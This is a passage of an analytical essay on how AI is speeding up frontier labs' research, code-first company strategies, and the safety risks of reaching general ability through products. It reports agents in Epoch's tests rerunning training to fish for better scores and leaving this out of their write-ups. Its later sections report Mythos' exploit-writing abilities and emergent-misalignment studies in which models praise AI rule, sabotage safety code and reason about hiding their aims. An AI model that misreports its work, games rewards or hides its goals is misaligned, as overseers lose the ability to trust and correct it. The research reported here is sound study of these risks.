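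Anthropic's researchers may be using the extra code well. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise in code means that coding agents alone have made them more than twice as productive. When code takes less effort to produce, engineers use more of it, for example by running experiments they would once have skipped. Others at METR disagree. Easier coding might also let people test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often. The jump from eightfold to 45-fold in a single quarter supports the sceptics, if Anthropic counted code the same way both times, because there is no sign in any other measure that its research sped up more than fivefold between spring and summer.

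Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring research. By its estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce this figure, so errors that the models share could affect both the work and the rating. Even if that 26 per cent had taken no human time, research and development would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.74), unless Claude also sped up the work that people led.

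Another internal experiment tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This kind of judgement is the part of research that coding does not cover, though choosing one step in a project somebody else designed is much easier than designing the project.

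### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They also compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

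Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. A company would get the same speedup if coding was half of its work and had become six times faster. Those figures are plausible, but many other combinations would fit equally well.

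This also agrees with Anthropic's risk report from a few months earlier, in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

The main estimate depends on debatable choices. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Earlier Claude models may have been better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first is right, part of the measured acceleration isn't real. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace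 hadn't changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports them. The evidence they can check mostly concerns well-defined tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most easily.

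METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He describes a loop in which a better model does more research work, more work adds up to more total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Compute could limit the second step, because researchers need chips to run experiments however quickly they write the code. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that compute was already the limit, but not a limit that appears a little later, which he always found more likely. The formula shows why such a limit could appear suddenly. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project, it hardly matters while coding takes half, but it prevents the project from ever going more than five times faster.

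### A sudden improvement at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −log(probability) for the pieces that actually come next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements and argued that they track the underlying progress of AI.

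*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Their loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

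The timing fits the argument about coding agents, since Anthropic's June report also describes 2026 as the year when models began to work autonomously for longer periods. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. It points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used compute that was already available.

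Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these explanations is right from 13 models by one company. Pachocki's forecast slightly favours the backlog. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. He would have less reason to put this in the future if AI had already caused the drop in 2026. The next year or so should help settle the matter, because a backlog runs out. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate long after February 2026, AI assistance becomes a much better explanation.

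Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not amount to an equal acceleration towards general AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Loss can apparently also improve faster without capabilities doing the same, since the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as extended reasoning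 before an answer.

### When agents try to do the research themselves

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project, from the idea to the finished experiment. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access.

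Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the two methods are compared after the same amount of training time, the figure falls to 15 per cent. Sol also seems to have produced its technique by copying older ones it knew about. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

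Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, so even a useless technique looks like an improvement. The reruns are described in Fable 5's records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who can't trust an agent's report must redo part of its work, which raises r in the speed-up formula.

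Two newer models didn't fully match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. This complicates any neat division of work in which people supply the ideas and agents carry them out.

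In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

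The agents completed all the engineering without help but failed at judgement. They started with ideas much like the human authors', then dropped them after testing on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised the research design in dozens of rounds, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiment. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

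Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. Even so, the faults were too basic for the reviewers' bias to explain them all.

Agents do better when the goal is to improve a single number. METR had several models work on a speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but said most amounted to adjusting settings.

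These failures don't contradict a doubling of Anthropic's pace. The tests by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues measured whether an agent can replace a researcher, but a coding agent speeds up research even if a person chooses every question and stops every bad experiment. The failures matter more for further gains, because a company with p at 50 per cent can at most double its speed. To go much further, it needs agents that can tell a promising result from a worthless one. The models in these tests couldn't do this reliably in mid-2026. Developers have since released stronger models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

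### Would automated research produce general ability?

Even fully automating AI research might not lead to general AI. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a data centre full of automated AI researchers would mostly get better at AI research. Models become good at what they practise, he says, and practice requires problems and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming has both, because the internet is full of programs. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no archive records how founders raise a round of venture capital.

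Reed argues that a model's ability to learn more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He also doubts that the researchers could simulate the missing work. They couldn't check whether a simulation resembled a job they didn't understand, and some of the necessary information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until somebody offers the product. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In an isolated laboratory, test scores would rise without much improvement in the work the tests represent.

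*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some support for his emphasis on data. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of each year's public data and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. However, the data improvements came from collecting and filtering text more skilfully, which is largely software work that a coding agent could speed up without any new contact with the outside world.

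The same is true of one of Reed's own examples, Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. An engineer there may spend a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a model. If most of that week goes to programming, an agent could shorten it to a day, and a developer could afford environments for many more kinds of work, though someone would still have to know what good work looks like in each kind.

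The best reply to Reed is that automated researchers could make models learn faster, and could test this inside the laboratory. They could keep an entire programming language, game or branch of science out of a model's training, then measure how much practice the model needed to become competent at it. A method that worked on hundreds of withheld subjects would probably also help a model learn a job that nobody at the company had ever done. Reed anticipates part of this reply and objects that nobody can judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems, just as evolution needed varied surroundings. But a laboratory already has many varied problems, even if too many of them have tidy answers.

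This reply doesn't show that a model would be able to run a company or negotiate a ceasefire when it is first released. It would have to learn on the job, as people do, though thousands of copies could practise at once and pool what they learned. That might take very little time in accounting, where results come back in days, but it would take longer in drug development, where trials take years no matter who designs them.

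AI companies have customers in many industries, so they are less isolated than the data centre in Reed's argument. One commenter on his essay expects these companies to deploy first wherever data is easy to get and to become more general from there. Reed would accept much of that, because he claims that wide use must come before general superintelligence. He suggests that developers may take over industries one at a time, running businesses that use their AI instead of only selling it.

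## How companies widen beyond the first product, or fail to

Taking over a second industry requires chips and engineers, and a company with a successful first product is already using most of its own. The code-first companies explained this step less than any other. Reflection and Poolside both planned to move from code to other fields, but neither said how a company would choose between serving its existing customers and building a wider model.

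### Three uses for the same chips

A developer can use a chip to serve customers, to improve the product they already buy, or to train something more general. Dario Amodei's example of an AI company's budget, in which $50 billion of compute brings in $150 billion from customers, gives a rough price for the third use. If customers are waiting, every dollar of compute that the company takes away from them costs it $3 in revenue. Whatever it does with that compute instead must eventually earn:

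required earnings = revenue given up × (1 + r)^t ÷ p

Here r is the yearly return that investors expect, t is the number of years before the work pays, and p is the chance that the work succeeds. The table uses a return of 30 per cent and invented values for the rest.

| Use of one dollar of compute | Years until it pays | Chance of success | Must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve customers | 0 | 100% | $3.00 |
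| Improve the current product | 0.5 | 80% | $4.28 |
| Train a more general model | 2 | 25% | $20.28 |

On these numbers, a general model has to earn almost five times as much per dollar spent as a product improvement. It may well do so, since the company could sell it to many more industries. But the company will see the lost revenue at the end of the month and won't know for two years whether the general model earns enough to make up for it.

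The conflict is worst for companies whose product sells well, because the computers they use for research could be earning revenue. Research on computers that would otherwise stand idle gives up no revenue, so it is almost free. Competition forces a successful company to keep training new models, but not necessarily broader ones. A coding company that is losing customers to a rival will usually want a better coding model, which belongs in the second row of the table.

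Before OpenAI narrowed its range of products in 2026, compute shifted unpredictably between teams, according to former employees cited in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Sam Altman tried to get more chips for everyone. In March 2026 he told staff that he would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", as Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. Getting more chips postpones the choice of which teams get compute, but it also brings larger bills, which make the next month's revenue matter more.

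### Reflection builds the general model first after all

Reflection announced its coding plan in March 2025. In July it launched Asimov, an agent that helps engineers understand a large code base by reading the code alongside design documents, tickets and team chats. It changed course in October, when Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* announced $2 billion in new funding and a plan to build general models that anyone could download. The company attributed the change to the success of its methods on autonomous coding, and said that "with this milestone unlocked" it would apply them to general agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and acts over many steps.

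Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave a more practical reason in an interview with the AI newsletter Turing Post (2026). He said that frontier reinforcement learning needs "an extremely powerful base model" to start from, that Meta's Llama 4 had turned out not to be very strong, and that he saw no other Western open model that would do. When asked whether Reflection was still making a coding model, he said it was making "a general agent model."

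Both explanations can be true, but the second is a problem for the domain-first strategy. It implies that Reflection couldn't excel at code until someone had built a strong general model, so the company had to take its second step before finishing the first.

Asimov probably contributed little to the change. Its launch version ran on other companies' models, according to a profile of Reflection that accompanies Chowdhery's *RL for Autonomous Coding*. In March 2026, Turing Post found that Asimov's sign-up page still sent visitors to a waitlist they couldn't join, so the product had likely brought in little feedback or revenue.

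Investors funded the new direction instead. After the $2 billion round, they reportedly invested another $2.5 billion in spring 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. Reflection then agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for up to $6.3 billion through 2029 and from the cloud company Nebius for more than $1 billion.

Antonoglou told Turing Post, "Applications will follow, but it's all hands on deck." The newsletter thought this might be a decent research strategy but much less obviously one for a start-up. A coding company can earn money and learn from customers while it improves its models, whereas Reflection had chosen "the slowest possible road in the fastest market". Reflection had largely avoided the conflict over compute only because it had so few customers to serve.

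### What went into Beam

Reflection released its flagship model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pretrained Beam from scratch on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 35 per cent were code, 40 per cent were web pages in English and other languages, and 24 per cent were scientific and technical text. During reinforcement learning, Reflection trained Beam on software engineering, competitive programming and command-line tasks, as well as mathematics, science, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. Reflection therefore prepared separate tasks for the new kinds of work rather than relying on coding skill to transfer to them.

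Coding probably did give Reflection experience with the training method. The main reinforcement learning run used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. It took four weeks on 10,500 chips, while pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips of the same type. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reported that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for experiments and evaluations. A team that has trained coding agents has already had to learn how to run sandboxes in large numbers.

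Antonoglou told Marshall about a lesson that applies well beyond code. Reflection wanted Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens, so it penalised unnecessary ones. He said that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection solved this by doing much more reinforcement learning, until the model learned to solve tasks in fewer tokens.

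This supports the modest version of the code-first argument, in which the company's methods carry over even if the model's skill doesn't. The support is limited, though, because Antonoglou may have known much of the method before Reflection trained its first coding agent. He had worked on AlphaGo and led post-training for Gemini before he co-founded the company.

### How Beam scored

Reflection told Fortune that Beam did about as well as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). GLM-5.2 is an open Chinese model from July that its developer had already replaced in August.

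The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis has scored Beam too. On the day of its release, Beam got 30 on the firm's Intelligence Index, ranking tenth among open-weight models, according to *Will a Reflection AI open-weight model rank as the #1 open-weights model* by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which put the leading open model at 46. Artificial Analysis changed the index substantially later that month. On the new version, Beam scored 18 in late November, and the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 or 47. Beam hadn't changed, so its lower score came from the new scale, but it was still far behind the leader.

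Beam also trailed the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to the companies' own published scores. The benchmark tests work done through typed commands, which is close to Reflection's original specialty. The result is therefore more informative about the domain-first strategy, since starting with code gave the company no visible lead even on closely related work.

Beam is a first model, though, and a larger one is already in training. Reflection designed Beam to be cheap to run. It uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection says it needs a third to a quarter of the computing of many models in its class. Artificial Analysis expected from early results that it would also use unusually few tokens.

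The finances look harder to fix. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on SpaceX's chips alone. Its median forecast for the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $35 million, enough to rent those chips for about a week. The forecast is very uncertain, ranging from $1 million to $350 million, but even the top figure would cover less than two and a half months. In October, Nvidia was reportedly in early talks to buy Reflection, hire its staff or invest more (Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). No deal had followed by late November. If Nvidia hires the team, Reflection will have followed Poolside, despite having changed course a year earlier.

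### Magic's silence

Magic has stayed closest to the original idea, as far as outsiders can tell. In August 2024 it announced a model called LTM-2-mini and $320 million in new funding, which brought its total raised to about $465 million. Magic said the model could take in 100 million tokens at once, or roughly ten million lines of code, which would let it use a company's entire code base as context. The company was training a larger version at the time.

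Magic has published little since, and there is no public evidence that it has widened beyond code. Its silence could mean that the project has stalled, but it could equally mean that Magic is following its plan, since a company that expects an automated engineer to build everything else doesn't need to show intermediate products. The $465 million would pay for about three months' rental of Reflection's SpaceX chips, so if Magic hasn't raised much more, it can't be training models on the scale that Reflection now considers necessary.

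### Anthropic extends a tool it already had

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, a version of its programming agent, Claude Code, for people who don't program. The user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude can sort the files, turn receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic said it released Cowork because customers had already begun using Claude Code for this kind of work. Boris Cherny favours this order, with technical customers first and everyone else later.

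Anthropic's work on coding gave it much of what it needed to expand into office work. Cowork uses much of the same agent software as Claude Code, and programmers had already shown demand for that software. Their payments had also helped fund the models. The conflict over compute was milder too, because programmers and office workers use the same Claude models. If Anthropic trains Claude to check a file before changing it, both groups benefit.

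But the extension was cheap mainly because Claude was already a general model. Reflection had no such model when it launched Asimov, so it had to spend billions of dollars to do what Anthropic could do with new software. Cowork is also a smaller change than the move from programming to office work suggests, since it handles files and operates programs much as a coding agent does. It doesn't bring Claude any closer to doing the work that happens in meetings or on a factory floor.

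### OpenAI drops its side quests

OpenAI began with a broad model and a growing collection of products. In September 2025 it launched Sora as an app in which people could make short AI videos, appear in them and share them in a feed like TikTok's. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on a web browser called Atlas, new hardware and shopping features for ChatGPT.

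In March 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, particularly for businesses. Quartz reported that OpenAI still planned at that point to bring video into ChatGPT. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and not offer video in ChatGPT either. A deal in which Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion also ended, before any money had changed hands.

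OpenAI closed Sora mainly to free up compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reports that, according to employees, Sora was using up chips while OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and Google. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, gives the same explanation. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* adds that Sora was unprofitable and exposed the company to copyright and safety disputes before a possible IPO. Under the formula, the decision was easy because closing the app freed many chips and gave up little revenue.

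But OpenAI kept the research behind Sora. The team moved to world simulation, the attempt to model how objects move and interact, to help improve robots. Robots are unlikely to earn OpenAI much soon, so revenue alone doesn't explain this choice. The app had been using chips that paying customers and general research also needed, so closing it could help both.

OpenAI was responding to customer demand as well as to its rival. Simo said in March that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January.

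爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese technology article, summarises TIME's later account of the change. The account attributes the lost ground in programming to a habit of judging models by the problems they could solve in the laboratory. Developers also cared whether a model could resume an interrupted task or work with many files at once. This is good evidence for the value of having a product, because benchmarks miss this kind of weakness and users notice it quickly.

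OpenAI had fallen behind in its general model as well as in the tools built on it. Altman told TIME that the company had made missteps "both in terms of product direction and specifically on pretraining in research", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Closing side projects could therefore fix only some of these problems.

The narrowing didn't last long. By August, OpenAI had put Codex's agent abilities into a broader product, ChatGPT Work, much as Anthropic did with Cowork. In both cases, the general model already existed, and the coding agent gave it a way to do more kinds of work. 爱范儿 also describes plans for a "personal AGI" that include chips, portable devices, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Even Sora may return, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

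### Training grounds or an ordinary technology company

Before the cuts, in late 2025, participants in an online forum debated why OpenAI was making a video app and a browser when it aimed at general AI. Some defended the products as useful for training. They reasoned that a fully general AI would need a good model of the physical world, and that millions of people making videos would expose mistakes in how Sora depicted physics. They also argued that a browser would let an AI act on most of the web and would produce records of agents at work, which OpenAI could use for training.

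Others thought OpenAI was an ordinary technology company that wanted to make an app for everything and sell advertising, because only that could justify its valuation. One participant suggested that talk of general AI helped sell this financial plan, and that the products would let OpenAI survive as a normal business if general AI took decades. Another doubted that OpenAI could still turn down any profitable opportunity.

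The events of March are strong evidence that OpenAI's products took resources from its research, because OpenAI was short of chips and Sora was using them. This weakens a further suggestion, that the products took nothing from the research. The reasoning was that if OpenAI was short of researchers but had plenty of money, it could hire other people to build apps, and the apps would justify data centres that the researchers could use later.

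They also weaken the training-ground argument, at least for Sora. OpenAI kept the researchers but gave up the users, which would be a strange choice if the users were helping to improve the model much more than the researchers could on their own. The argument is stronger for Codex, where users revealed problems that OpenAI had missed.

The closure of an unprofitable app in March is weaker evidence that business incentives had taken over. A company that cared only about profit would have closed it, but so would one that cared only about general AI and needed the chips. Advertising separates the two motives a little better. OpenAI kept testing ads in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT while it cut other consumer projects. Ads teach a model very little about doing intellectual work, so OpenAI must want them for the money, and business incentives clearly influence which products survive.

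They may have less influence over what OpenAI does with the proceeds. The share of compute a company uses for general research each month would be much better evidence of its priorities than its list of products. If that share fell while revenue rose, the sceptics would have a strong case.

### Is coding the quickest general route?

Simo presented the change as a matter of competition, but there is also a technical case for it. A coding agent can operate most software, businesses pay well for it, and it helps the company's own researchers, which a video app doesn't. On this view, a company that devotes its computing power to coding will reach other fields sooner than one that divides it among video, shopping and a browser.

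OpenAI's next few months fit the argument fairly well. In August it showed TIME an early version of Astra, its next model. Sixteen agents worked together on research-level mathematics, and the model operated several programs at high speed and did what the company considered a week's work for a junior AI researcher. These abilities, which go well beyond those of a programming tool, appeared after OpenAI had concentrated on one.

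On the same Tuesday in March that Altman told staff Sora would close, he said that OpenAI had finished the initial development of Spud, its next major model, so the chips that Sora gave up can't have contributed to that stage. OpenAI had also been trying to repair its pretraining, and a better base model would be better at mathematics and office work whatever products the company sold.

The argument also works much better for a company that already has a strong general model. OpenAI and Anthropic could concentrate on a coding product and still improve a model trained on much of the world's writing. Reflection concentrated on coding too, but found that it lacked such a model and had to stop to build one.

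Even for OpenAI, coding extends only to what can be done through a computer. A model can write a robot's software without knowing how a wet glass will slip, and programming gives it no experience of handling one. By keeping Sora's researchers on world simulation, OpenAI was funding a second way for its models to learn about the physical world.

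## Safety risks of reaching generality through products

OpenAI and Anthropic extended their coding agents to office work because customers wanted it. But training a model on software can also give it abilities nobody asked for. The clearest example is breaking into computers, which requires much of the same knowledge as protecting them.

### Better code and better hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of tests by Anthropic's researchers.

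An attacker has to find a vulnerability, or flaw, in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but bad at writing exploits. It made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and produced two working exploits. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way into a system and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a thousand-run search that cost less than $20,000.

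Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit one. This is plausible because a model repairing a program must work out which unexpected input would break it, and an attacker needs the same information. Developing an exploit also takes many steps of trying, checking and correcting, which is how a coding agent works.

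Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, doubts this account. He suspects that Mythos was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on hacking itself. He offers no record of such training, but it would have been easy to do because successful hacks can be verified and rewarded. For example, Carlini's team used a tool that detects memory errors so reliably that all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and the team reported were real. Anthropic's statement could also be true in a narrow sense if its ordinary coding tasks included many security repairs.

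If Millidge is right, a developer can avoid much of the danger by leaving hacking out of its training. On Anthropic's account, any company that builds a good enough coding agent also gets a hacking tool, even if its customers only want help with payroll software. Mythos improved sharply in general ability at the same time as in hacking, which gives Anthropic's account some support, but only the training records could show which account is right.

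### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing, where the jump was clearly real. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also found a step up in its own tests. Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

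The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and that spending may explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

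Seven months is a long time for people who have to repair software. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its best model was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A developer can prepare for an ability it trains on purpose, but it may not discover one that emerges as a by-product until it tests the finished model.

The usual reply is that defenders get the same skill. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as defenders did from earlier automatic testing tools, though they admit the transition may be tumultuous. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the researchers had found still had no patch. Holding the model back gave defenders a head start, but a developer can do this only while it controls access. Reflection and Poolside publish their models' weights, so neither company could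 restrict a dangerous skill discovered after release.

### From insecure code to general malice

A small amount of training can change a model's habits across many kinds of tasks, and bad habits can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw, and doesn't mention the flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over people or gave advice that would have injured the user.

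This happened in about 20 per cent of answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it is still striking for a model fine-tuned only on code.

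In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The assistant's code was as flawed as before, but the model hardly misbehaved elsewhere, so the flaws alone didn't cause the change. A plausible explanation is that training makes a model act more like someone who would write the examples. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably less trustworthy in other ways than someone who provides it for a class.

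Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same effect. They then trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, twice each. Only two misbehaved consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep an average of 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

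Early stopping is easy, but it may not help the companies that most need it. The task here was to write insecure code, which no developer wants, whereas a company training a commercial coding agent wants the last few per cent of performance because its rivals will have it. The low overall rate is also less reassuring given the finding about size, since commercial models tend to be large.

### When cheating on tests spreads

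No company sets out to train models on insecure code, but coding agents do learn to cheat on their tests, as Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 did. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else such a model learns. Anthropic published their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025.

Researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. The model then trained on real coding environments that Anthropic used for its products and that were vulnerable to these tricks. It learned to cheat, and its scores on unrelated tests of misbehaviour rose at about the same time. It also did two things it had not been trained to do. When given code from a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, and when simply asked about its goals, it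 produced reasoning about hiding its real aims in half of its answers.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the cheating by closing the loopholes or penalising their use. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the control experiment with the security class, because a model that has permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against cheating increased misbehaviour.

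Later work suggests inoculation is useful but fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another experiment in which it cut misbehaviour from about 20 to 3 per cent, but certain prompts could bring much of it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that the permission has to be in the prompt. Training a model beforehand on documents meant to have the same effect did not protect it.

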